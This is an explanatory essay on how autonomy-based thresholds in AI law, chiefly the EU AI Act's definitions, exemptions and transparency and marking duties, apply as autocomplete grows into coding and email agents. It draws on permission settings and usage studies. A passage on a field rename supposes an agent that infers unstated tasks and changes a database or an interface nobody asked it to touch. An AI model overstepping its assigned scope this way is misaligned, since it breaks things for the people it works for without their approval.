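# Why autonomy-based thresholds in AI rules erode as autocomplete becomes agentic

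## What do AI rules mean by autonomy, and why do they exempt small assistance?

An autonomy-based threshold is a test in an artificial intelligence (AI) law or policy that applies a rule only to tools with enough autonomy. Autonomy here means the extent to which a system produces results or takes actions without a person directing or approving each step. The threshold exempts limited automation, such as spell-checking, formatting and short completions, which the rule-makers thought too small to regulate. It covers tools that write new material, make decisions about people or act alone. Such thresholds work best for products that stay on one side of them, which many products no longer do.

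In the code editor Cursor, for example, a feature called Tab shows suggested code in grey as a programmer types. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion, which may be the rest of a word or a change to several lines. Pressing it again moves the programmer to where the software predicts the next edit, which can be in a different file. So a person who keeps pressing one key may finish a word or carry a change through a whole project. In IBM's *Get code predictions*, a tutorial for the company's Bob editor, one press adds a function that checks email addresses, the next jumps to line 37, and a third inserts code there that uses the new function.

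The programmer approves every edit in these sequences, but the software chooses where the next one goes and what it contains. It is hard to identify the keypress at which assistance ends. There doesn't seem to be a dividing line inside the software either. On Cursor's forum, a user called jason_Mao asked *Are ‘tab to jump’ and “tab code editing” supported by two different models?*, and the reply was that one model does both.

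Five kinds of tool cover the range that the rules have to deal with.

| Tool | What it does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Flags or corrects words already on the page | Accepts or ignores each correction |
| Phrase completion (ordinary autocomplete) | Proposes the next words or lines of code | Accepts the proposal or keeps typing |
| Smart reply | Proposes a whole short answer to a message | Picks an answer and sends it |
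| Inline agent | Plans and makes several changes in an editor, inbox or document | Gives one instruction, then checks the changes |
| Background agent | Works on a task while the user is elsewhere | Reads the report when the work has finished |

These are kinds of feature, and one product can contain several. Real Python's *Cursor*, an entry on a programming tutorial site, lists code completion, inline edits, chat and a multi-agent interface in the same editor. Cursor's Tab feature falls somewhere between phrase completion and the inline agent because it offers one edit at a time and needs no instruction.

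### The AI Act's low floor

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It regulates AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". They may adapt after deployment, and they infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

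The phrase about autonomy in the EU's definition of AI hardly keeps simple tools out. The explanatory paragraph on the *Recital 12* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only systems that work solely under full manual control fail this condition. A system that needs a person to type the input still passes, so long as the person does not explicitly and exactly specify the output. Phrase completion passes easily on that reading, since the writer types half of a sentence and leaves the other half open. The Commission also lists language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) among its examples of AI. It treats adaptation after deployment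 as optional, because the definition uses the word "may" at that point.

The *degree* of autonomy plays almost no part in deciding whether software is an AI system. According to a later part of the guidelines, a provider should weigh it when designing human oversight for a system.

The definition excludes software mainly through the word "infers". The Commission leaves out what it calls basic data processing, which is software that follows fixed, human-written rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Its examples include a database that sorts customers and a program that averages survey answers. It also leaves out chess programs that rely on classical rules of thumb, and forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature.

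A spell-checker that looks words up in a stored list is probably outside the definition, while one that runs on a language model is inside. An older grammar checker might also be inside, because the Commission counts classical language processing "based on grammatical knowledge" among the techniques of AI. The user sees the same red underline in all of these cases. Ordinary spreadsheets are also on the excluded list, but only if they contain no AI-enabled functions, so a software update can bring a familiar program within the Act without the customer doing anything.

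Lawyers have complained about this. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says that working out whether a particular tool infers "will be complex", and Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”* says the guidelines "muddy the waters further". The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's page *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* says the Commission will update them as cases arise. Among the five kinds of tool, though, the difficulty mostly affects the spell-checker, because the others now typically run on trained models. Zed's *Edit Prediction*, the documentation for another code editor, says that a large language model generates its completions.

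The Act can set such a low threshold for what counts as an AI system because meeting it triggers few duties by itself. The European Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Duties apply to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and systems that call for transparency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed and trimmed much else in the Act but left the definition of an AI system unchanged. The obligations of an autocomplete feature's maker therefore depend on the scope of those duties and the exemptions from them.

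Outside the AI Act, "autonomy" can require far more independence from humans. The AI glossary of Dorset Council, a local authority in England, repeats the British government's 2023 account, in which autonomy means that some systems can make decisions "without the intent or ongoing control of a human". No autocomplete feature comes close to that. Yet the same glossary includes software that only assists human judgement in its definition of automated decision-making. A smart reply feature would therefore be autonomous under the AI Act but not under the British account, and a reader could infer little from either answer about whether any duty applies.

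### Four tests for an exemption

Rule-makers have mostly relied on four tests to separate small assistance from the rest, often more than one of them in the same law.

Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, but "standard editing" is exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, which "does not involve generating new content".

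The AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment, but Article 6(3) exempts some systems in those uses from the high-risk rules. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches job boards and CV databases and gives recruiters a shortlist. This tool is not exempt because it strongly influences who can be hired, even though it doesn't make the hiring decision.

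The Commission's guidelines on the definition give the example of a system that recommends a job candidate. Its output is a recommendation if people evaluate it, and becomes a decision if the employer applies it automatically. The model and its ranking may be identical in both cases, but in the second, nobody reads the ranking before it takes effect.

One test is whether a person approves the result. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission describes review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content", so a quick proofread does not count. This test depends on what people do with the software's output, so the same paragraph from the same model may need a label at one newspaper but not at another.

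Some AI rules use lists of named tools to show what they cover. EU rules require providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission lists "AI-enabled text and code auto-completion techniques" among its examples of what falls outside this duty, and coding agents that can interact directly with people among its examples of what falls inside it. US state laws also use lists of named tools. A small company can check a list quickly without hiring a lawyer, but the list depends on companies not changing what they call their tools. In mid-2025, Cursor's documentation called Tab "our native autocomplete feature". Cursor's sales page, *Next-action prediction*, now advertises it with the words "Beyond autocomplete".

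The tests all give the same result at the two ends of the table. A spell-checker passes all of them, and a background agent that screens job applicants and sends out the rejections by itself fails all of them. For the tools in between, the results differ. A smart reply is new text, which counts against it, but it seldom decides anything and a person chooses whether to send it. The recruiters' shortlist may contain hardly any new prose, but it greatly influences a person's prospects. By choosing one test over another, a legislator also chooses which of these tools to regulate.

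Only the approval test measures autonomy directly. The content test concerns the kind of output, the decision test concerns its consequences, and a list records an earlier judgement about a type of product. These three serve as autonomy thresholds because, for a long time, tools that did little by themselves also produced little and decided nothing.

### The case for exempting small help

The main argument is proportionality, the principle that a rule's burden should match the risk. The AI Act's legislators applied it in *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, which states that narrow procedural tasks "pose only limited risks", even in a high-risk setting. Software that improves the tone of a finished document adds "only an additional layer to a human activity". A person has already done the thinking, so if the software does its job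 badly, the likely result is a clumsy sentence. It would be strange to require a risk-management system for a tone checker just because a personnel department uses it.

Compliance also costs money and sometimes brings little benefit. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission accepts that the cost of marking may in certain cases be "disproportionate to marginal gains", and it waives marking for some strictly technical output that stays inside a company. Legislators applied the same reasoning to products in 2026. A component of a machine or device can make an AI system high-risk if it serves a safety function, and Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that features meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not serve one.

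Labelling every corrected typo would also defeat the purpose of marking, which is to let people tell artificial content from other content. A great deal of typed text passes through a spell-checker, so if one correction were enough to trigger the mark, it would soon be nearly everywhere. The Commission has a related worry that people who constantly see on-screen warnings will stop noticing them, which it calls "banner blindness". Over-labelling could harm disabled people too. The Commission exempts assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into text or speech, and without that exemption the rule would mark their words as artificial.

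These are good arguments, and few people would want the typo label, but they all depend on the size of the effect. The recital exempts the tone checker because its task is narrow and a person has already done the real work. If the same button begins to rewrite a document's argument, or to draft it from scratch, that reasoning no longer applies, whatever the button is called. An exemption based on a tool's actual effect, rather than its product type, can account for such a change.

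### Who decides where a tool falls

The AI Act divides its duties between two main actors, providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. For a code editor with AI features, the provider is the company that sells it, and the deployer might be a bank whose staff write software with it. The bank's programmers are not separate deployers, because they act under its instructions. A student who has a chatbot write homework is not a deployer either, because that use is personal, but the chatbot's provider keeps all its duties. One organisation can hold both roles, as when a firm builds a system for its own use.

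Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on its *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. In practice, the provider classifies its own product first, and market surveillance authorities check the result. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding sensitive uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost any use, its intended purpose would include high-risk uses unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. This should concern sellers of writing assistants, who tend to describe their products broadly.

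A deployer can also make an ordinary system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, and under Article 25 of the Act it may then take on the provider's duties. For example, an employer might take on these duties if it bought a general writing assistant to tidy up its letters and then used it to rank job applicants.

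## How did autocomplete become software that acts on its own?

A general writing assistant can tidy letters and rank job applicants because its language model performs the same operation for both. The model takes the text so far and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Other software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

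A phrase completion and a smart reply may differ only in where the software stops. Suppose someone has typed "Thanks for" in an email. The model might give "your" a probability of 0.5 and then, after "your", give "help" a probability of 0.4, so the continuation "your help" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. An autocomplete feature could stop there and show the two words in grey. If the software keeps adding words until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a message, the result is a whole reply. In a code file, the same process produces a function.

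An agent also needs a way to act. Developers list tools in the model's input, such as one that reads a file and another that runs a command, and include a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then predicts what comes next, which may well be another request. This repeats until the output contains no request, or a person or a time limit stops it.

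*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It also cites a shorter definition by the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses the same arrangement for the measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives a model a "scaffold" that supplies the tools and manages the loop.

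The loop was of little use until models became fairly reliable. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. Feeding the results back helps because the model then produces each step from text that includes any error message from the step before.

A model good enough to run an agent loop can also finish sentences. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists new features ranging from one-click replies to an inbox that picks out urgent bills, and credits one model, Gemini 3, with many of them. Makers still have reasons to use a separate model for autocomplete, such as speed, because a grey suggestion has to appear before the typist moves on. Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code lets users choose a model just for these suggestions. But these are reasons of cost and convenience, and a regulator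 who inspected only the model could not tell which kind of feature it would run.

A product's autonomy therefore depends heavily on what its maker builds around the model, including how long the loop runs, which tools the model can use, and which requests need a person's approval. An email model with no tools can only propose text. If the maker adds a tool that sends mail but requires the user to approve each message, the user still controls what goes out. If the maker removes the approval step, the same model sends mail on its own. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, one that depends on the user's habits and the product's design as well as on the model.

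### From suggested replies to sent mail

Google's Smart Reply was an early case of software that could write a whole message. It offered short answers that a phone user could send with one tap (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, *Smart Reply*, 2016). By 2016, it was assisting with 10% of all mobile responses in Inbox by Gmail, then one of Google's email apps.

Smart Reply picked these answers from a stored set of responses rather than composing them word by word. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes the process. A model first estimated how likely the user was to type a short reply, and if the estimate fell below a threshold, the system offered nothing. Otherwise, the system searched the set for the hundred or so responses that best fitted the message. It then cut these down to about three, removing near-duplicates and making sure that two positive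 answers came with a negative one, or two negative answers with a positive one.

*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a feature that used a large neural language model to suggest text as the user typed, with the aim of reducing repetitive typing. It generated new wording, but the person was still doing the writing. Even then, the tool that generated more took over less of the task, since Smart Reply replaced the writing while only choosing from a list.

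*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on email tools for phones, cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared sentence suggestions with whole-message suggestions. With whole messages, people became editors and worked faster, but they felt a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content with sentence suggestions.

Google combined the two approaches in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Smart Replies had become "Suggested Replies", which can match a user's tone and style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and the software uses the conversation to draft an answer in the user's style, which the user can refine before approving. If a rule written in 2017 had exempted "suggested replies", which were then selected from a stored list, its wording would now cover software that writes the replies itself.

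Microsoft went further that spring with Copilot, the assistant in its Outlook email program. According to *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026), users in the company's early-access programme could request, revise and send an email within one chat. Copilot could also answer meeting invitations under a standing instruction, such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if I am free." The user approves the instruction once, and Copilot applies it to future invitations, so it's difficult to say whether a person has approved each reply. Users can also type commands to archive, delete and move messages, or have Copilot create inbox rules. By the end of April, Copilot could sort mail and highlight important items before the user asked, according to *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* (Mitchell, 2026).

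Companies differ on whether an assistant needs the user's approval to send an email. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported in August 2026 that Claude could now write and send Gmail messages without asking for permission. Google seems to be keeping the approval step for Gemini. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) found text strings in the Gmail app that point to an unreleased feature for handing inbox tasks to Gemini, which would wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking a task as complete. Google may change this before release, but if it doesn't, two assistants could work in the same mailbox under opposite rules about sending.

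### From grey text to pull requests

Programmers had such tools sooner. GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, introduced its own Copilot in 2021. It offered grey-text completions like those Cursor shows today. In October 2024, GitHub (2024) previewed a feature that took one written prompt, proposed changes across several files, and showed them directly in the editor for the programmer to review.

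In February 2025, *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions (preview)* (Murtaugh and Holland, 2025) announced two more features. Next-edit suggestions lead the programmer from one change to the next, much as Cursor's Tab feature does. If someone renames a class from Point to Point3D, for example, Copilot suggests adding a z coordinate to the definition and then to the distance calculation. Agent mode runs commands, detects errors and fixes them. It can also infer tasks that the user "did not specify" but that the request needs. Both features anticipate what the programmer wants, but next-edit suggestions wait for a keypress at each change, while agent mode can make many changes without waiting.

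GitHub's background agent can work while the programmer's editor is closed. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it runs in a temporary environment where it can explore the code, make changes on a branch (a separate line of work within the project) and run tests. It can then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. A team can also set it to start on a schedule or whenever someone reports a problem. Each session can last at most 59 minutes, and each task is limited to one branch and one pull request. Until 2026 the agent mainly wrote code. GitHub then added research sessions that answer broad questions about a project (*Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

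In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) let users of Visual Studio Code set a permission level for each session. The current levels, according to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, are these:

- *Manual permissions*, the default, asks the user to confirm any action that the user's settings don't already approve.
- *Assisted permissions* has a second language model assess each action, and asks the user only about those it doesn't approve.
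- *Allow all* runs everything without confirmation.

A separate mode called Autopilot also approves every action, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. In an experimental version, another model judges whether the task is complete. After making the request, a person may have nothing more to do until the task ends.

GitHub offers all of this under one product name, and a single dropdown in the chat window lets users choose whether to ask a question, draft a plan or run the agent. GitHub also classifies features as "assistive" or "agentic". It describes assistive features as tools that people use while they work on a task, and agentic ones as able to work without direct supervision, though they typically need approval for sensitive actions. It lists next-edit suggestions as assistive and Copilot's code review as agentic, even though the review's output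 also consists of suggestions. So GitHub sorts the features partly by whether a person is present, which isn't quite the same as sorting them by how much the software does or decides.

Other code editors have moved in the same direction. Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that over the past year they went from editing files by hand to working with agents that write most of their code. They also concede that engineers are still "micromanaging individual agents" and switching between too many windows. This suggests that engineers still supervised the agents fairly closely, at least when the company released this version.

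### One rename, done three ways

A small job shows how much the settings matter. Suppose a programmer wants to rename a field (a named slot in a record) from "name" to "fullName". The field is defined once and used nine times, three times in the same file and six times in two other files.

With completion, the programmer types the new name at the definition. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* explains that Copilot then suggests updating the name elsewhere in the file. One press of Tab moves to the suggested edit and a second accepts it, so nine uses take 18 presses. Typing the new name and opening the two other files bring the total to 21 actions, or somewhat fewer if one suggestion covers several neighbouring lines.

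With an inline agent, the programmer types one instruction, "rename this field everywhere". The model's first output requests a search, and the scaffold returns a list of the ten places. The next outputs request edits to the three files, and another requests a test run. If a test fails because the agent missed a use, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model, which requests another edit. If nothing goes wrong, the manual setting produces up to four confirmation prompts, one for each file and one for the tests. Including the instruction, the programmer takes up to five actions, compared with one under "Allow all".

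With the background agent, the programmer types the same instruction on GitHub, asks for a pull request and goes to do something else. The agent creates the branch, makes the edits, runs the tests, writes the descriptions and opens the pull request. In the other two cases, most of the steps around the edits still have to be done. If the team has set the agent to start whenever someone reports a problem, a colleague's complaint about the confusing field name could start the work, and the programmer would do nothing until the review.

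| Method | Programmer's actions before review | What the programmer sees before it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-edit suggestions | About 21 | Every change |
| Inline agent, manual permissions | Up to 5 | Each file edit and the test command |
| Inline agent, all actions allowed | 1 | Nothing |
| Background agent, on request | 1 | Nothing |
| Background agent, automatic start | 0 | Nothing |

The two inline rows describe the same agent and possibly the same model, but with a different choice selected in a menu. The user can change that choice in the middle of a session unless their organisation has restricted the menu.

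The number of human actions is a poor measure of autonomy on its own, however. Many code editors have long had a rename command that uses fixed rules rather than AI to change every use of a name at once. It takes a couple of actions, and nobody worries about it because the programmer has specified the result exactly. JetBrains, another maker of code editors, now has a setting that lets its AI autocomplete suggest edits based on that command. A programmer who accepts one such suggestion might complete the whole rename in fewer actions than someone supervising an agent. Another setting automatically requests the next suggestion when the user accepts the last, and a third reduces the number of confirmation prompts.

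Who decides the scope of the job matters more than the number of keypresses. The field might also name a database column or belong to an interface that other companies' software relies on, and renaming it there could break things. A programmer who uses completion has to open those files and will probably stop to think. An agent that infers unstated tasks might treat the database as part of the request. If nobody confirms its actions, the programmer might first learn of the change from a line in the pull request.

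### How long agents run and who approves their actions

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much people let agents do. Its February 2026 study covered millions of interactions, some from Claude Code, its coding agent, and some from other companies' software that uses its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

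The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and improvements to the product played a part, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Turn length is an imperfect measure, as the company acknowledges, because a faster model does more work in the same number of minutes.

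The same study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be right, but those who reach 750 sessions could also have been more confident from the start. The figures also don't measure how well either habit works as a check on the agent.

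For other companies' products, Anthropic could examine only single actions. About 73% of these actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% in complex ones. A Claude model made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

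The approval figures date from when users had to opt in to autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how, in March 2026, the default settings still required approval for every file change and command. By the summer, many users had found ways to skip these approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had either used that bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

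On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, later versions extend the default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code, although organisations that use the company's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Users can return to manual mode with one keystroke.

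So between July and September, Claude Code could have kept the same name and model but changed whether a person approves each action, without the user doing anything. This can also differ between two customers with the same version, depending on which configuration their employers have chosen.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a classifier to measure who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Whether a person "directs" the agent in a typical session therefore depends on which kind of decision a rule counts.

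Each prompt in that study set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People the classifier rated as experts at the task, who are best able to check the work, set off about twelve actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much the software does alone.

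METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR times people on software tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. People often confuse the horizon with how long an agent runs, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for five hours.

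Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4. Around that time, even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted well under an hour. Anthropic compares these figures with caution, because the first measures the difficulty of test tasks and the second measures elapsed time in real work. Still, together they suggest that users were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle.

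No reliable figure of this kind exists for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and Metavert found no later update when it checked in October. The estimates are unreliable because there are too few long tasks with known answers. METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. A legal threshold based on task length would be limited by the same shortage.

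Run length also doesn't measure work done in parallel. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started one chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the top tenth. AI edits per developer nearly tripled between January 2026 and the autumn. These are Cursor's figures about its own customers, and they don't measure how carefully anyone read the edits.

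Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, which comes from outside the companies, sampled the 1,805 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found that 21% carried a visible sign of an agent's work. The true share is probably higher, because people can submit an agent's code under their own names. Code that a programmer accepts from autocomplete carries no such sign, no matter how much of the file it makes up.

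## Does generating new content mark a usable line?

The EU AI Act requires a mark on much AI-written prose, but not on AI-written code. Article 50(2) requires output to be marked so that other software can recognise it as artificial, and it covers audio, images and video as well as text. Article 50(1) requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with AI.

Both duties fall on the provider, so a sales manager who uses Gemini to write to a customer has no obligations under either paragraph, though Google may have obligations under both. Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

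The interaction duty has applied to all systems since 2 August 2026. The marking duty began on the same day for new systems, but those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Most established writing tools have therefore only just become subject to the marking duty, and there is hardly any enforcement to learn from.

The detail is in the European Commission's transparency guidelines. The Commission approved their content on 20 July and left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). Most of the translations are now available on the Commission's page for the document, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission calls them a "first interpretation", but Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to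 use them as their main reference.

### Interacting and generating

The European Commission considers a system to interact with people if the two sides can exchange information or actions "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". One prompt and one reply are enough. The Commission exempts autocomplete without giving a reason, although autocomplete might seem to qualify because it responds to whatever the user types. The reason is presumably that people don't talk to autocomplete or mistake it for a person.

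Agents are covered if they can interact with the people instructing them or with anyone else while carrying out a task, for example by making bookings or managing correspondence. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Its provider can't always know in advance whether it will interact with a person, so the Commission wants the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

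The marking duty covers text that AI has only partly written or altered, including text that mixes AI and human writing. The main exemptions are for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Editing stops being standard once it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". An agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests don't need to be marked, but any text it produces for people to read does.

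The Commission applies the exemptions to each output, not to the product as a whole. The same writing assistant can correct grammar without marking the result but have to mark a summary. This suits products with many features, and it prevents a company from exempting a drafting tool by also offering a spell-checker.

Even with this line, the provider's software has to determine which outputs need a mark, and a single pass over a document might fix twenty commas and also change a claim. The Commission says only that such assessments depend on the case. A cautious provider could mark everything, but that would bring back the label on every corrected typo.

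### One email with five kinds of help

Suppose the sales manager is answering a customer who wants to know where an order is. Her software could help in any of these ways.

| Help with the email | Must the provider reveal the AI? (Article 50(1)) | Must it mark the text? (Article 50(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects "delivrey" | No | No |
| Completes "We expect it to" with "arrive on Thursday" | No | Unclear |
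| Suggests a two-sentence reply, which she sends with one tap | Not to the customer, if her tap counts as proper review | Probably, unless the reply is short enough to escape |
| Rewrites her draft in a more formal style | To her, unless it is obvious; not to the customer | Probably |
| Reads the customer's message, looks up the order and sends an answer | Yes, to the customer, and to her unless it is obvious | Yes, with the same doubt about short texts |

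Only the first row is easy, because the Commission names spellchecking as standard editing.

The last three words of the completed sentence, the only part the customer cares about, are new, so under the Commission's definition the software has done more than standard editing. Auto-completion is exempt from the interaction duty, but the Commission doesn't mention it in connection with marking. The strongest basis for exempting it from marking is a separate exclusion for outputs in the form of a "short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", with examples that include single words and image captions. "Arrive on Thursday" is longer than a word and shorter than many captions, so it is probably excluded, but a completion of fifteen words might not be.

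In practice, the voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which independent experts finished in June 2026, gives providers a firmer answer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the code requires a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content) only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Plain text can't carry metadata, the other main kind of mark, so a signatory can leave shorter plain text unmarked. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply.

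The 200-token limit exempts nearly every completion and most suggested replies. The guidelines contain no such number, so a provider that hasn't signed the code must decide for itself how short a text must be to qualify. The limit may also change, because the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

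Whether a suggested reply must be marked depends partly on how the software produced it. Output that merely reproduces or arranges existing content needs no mark, so the duty would not have covered Google's original Smart Reply, which picked answers from a stored set. It does cover the 2026 successor, which writes new text, at least when the reply is long enough. The content test works well here because the change from selecting replies to writing them also changes whether the duty applies.

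Whether the customer must be told is a separate question. AI-generated replies need no disclosure if they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". The European Commission warns that the mere possibility of review isn't enough, but it doesn't say whether reading two sentences and tapping one counts as proper review.

The rewrite shows that the marking rules are unclear about style. Suppose the software makes the manager's draft more formal without changing any facts. Under the definition of standard editing, a material change of style is enough to require a mark. But the Commission's examples of text that needs marking include rewriting that "changes style, structure and meaning", which on a literal reading requires all three. Its examples of exempt edits include minor stylistic polishing that doesn't change the style, which is hard to picture. A tone button could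 therefore count as a narrow, low-risk task under the Act's high-risk rules, as Recital 53 suggests, and still produce text that needs a mark.

If the manager types an instruction for the rewrite, she is probably interacting with the software, so its provider must make sure she knows that she is. A clear label on the button would probably be enough.

When an agent sends the message itself, the customer must learn that an AI wrote to them. The Commission gives the example of an AI label at the top of the email. A signature such as "sent by my assistant" would not be enough, because the Commission considers generic references to an "assistant" ambiguous. People who receive Gmail messages that Claude sends by itself should therefore see such a notice. If Gemini waits for confirmation before sending the same message, the recipient could get it without a notice.

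The duty to notify the recipient depends on the software's autonomy, and the duty to watermark depends on the amount and kind of text, so either can apply without the other. A 100-word email from an agent needs a visible notice but, for a signatory of the code, no watermark. If software drafts a 400-word email and the manager checks and sends it, the email needs a watermark but no notice.

### Many small suggestions

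The short-text exclusion works badly when short texts accumulate. In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a writer types 40 characters and accepts twelve suggestions of 25 characters each. The software wrote 300 of the finished text's 340 characters, or 88%, even though each suggestion is only four or five words and about 7% of the whole.

At this length, the code of practice would require no watermark even if the software had written everything at once. But suppose the message is ten times as long, with 400 typed characters and 120 suggestions. The software has then written 3,000 characters, or about 750 tokens at four characters per token. A signatory would have to watermark that text if the software had produced it all at once. But each of the 120 suggestions is only about six tokens long, far below the limit, even though the reader may receive the same words.

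A rule could avoid this by treating the finished text as the output. The Commission does something similar for virtual reality and three-dimensional content, where providers mark the final form of each asset. It gives no equivalent rule for a text that someone assembles from suggestions. It says that mixed human and AI content counts as synthetic, which suggests judging the text as a whole. But it also says that the duty concerns each output of a system, which suggests judging each suggestion separately. An autocomplete feature never outputs the finished email. The writer may also have used tools from two or three companies, and no company would know what the others' tools contributed.

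A reasonable argument for leaving such texts unmarked is that someone who accepts 120 suggestions has had 120 chances to reject one, and may have steered the text more than someone who asks for a whole draft. The email experiment by Fu and colleagues also supports this argument. But the share of typed characters is a poor measure of how much a particular writer steered. One person may weigh every phrase while another presses Tab until the paragraph ends, and the provider has the same duty in both cases.

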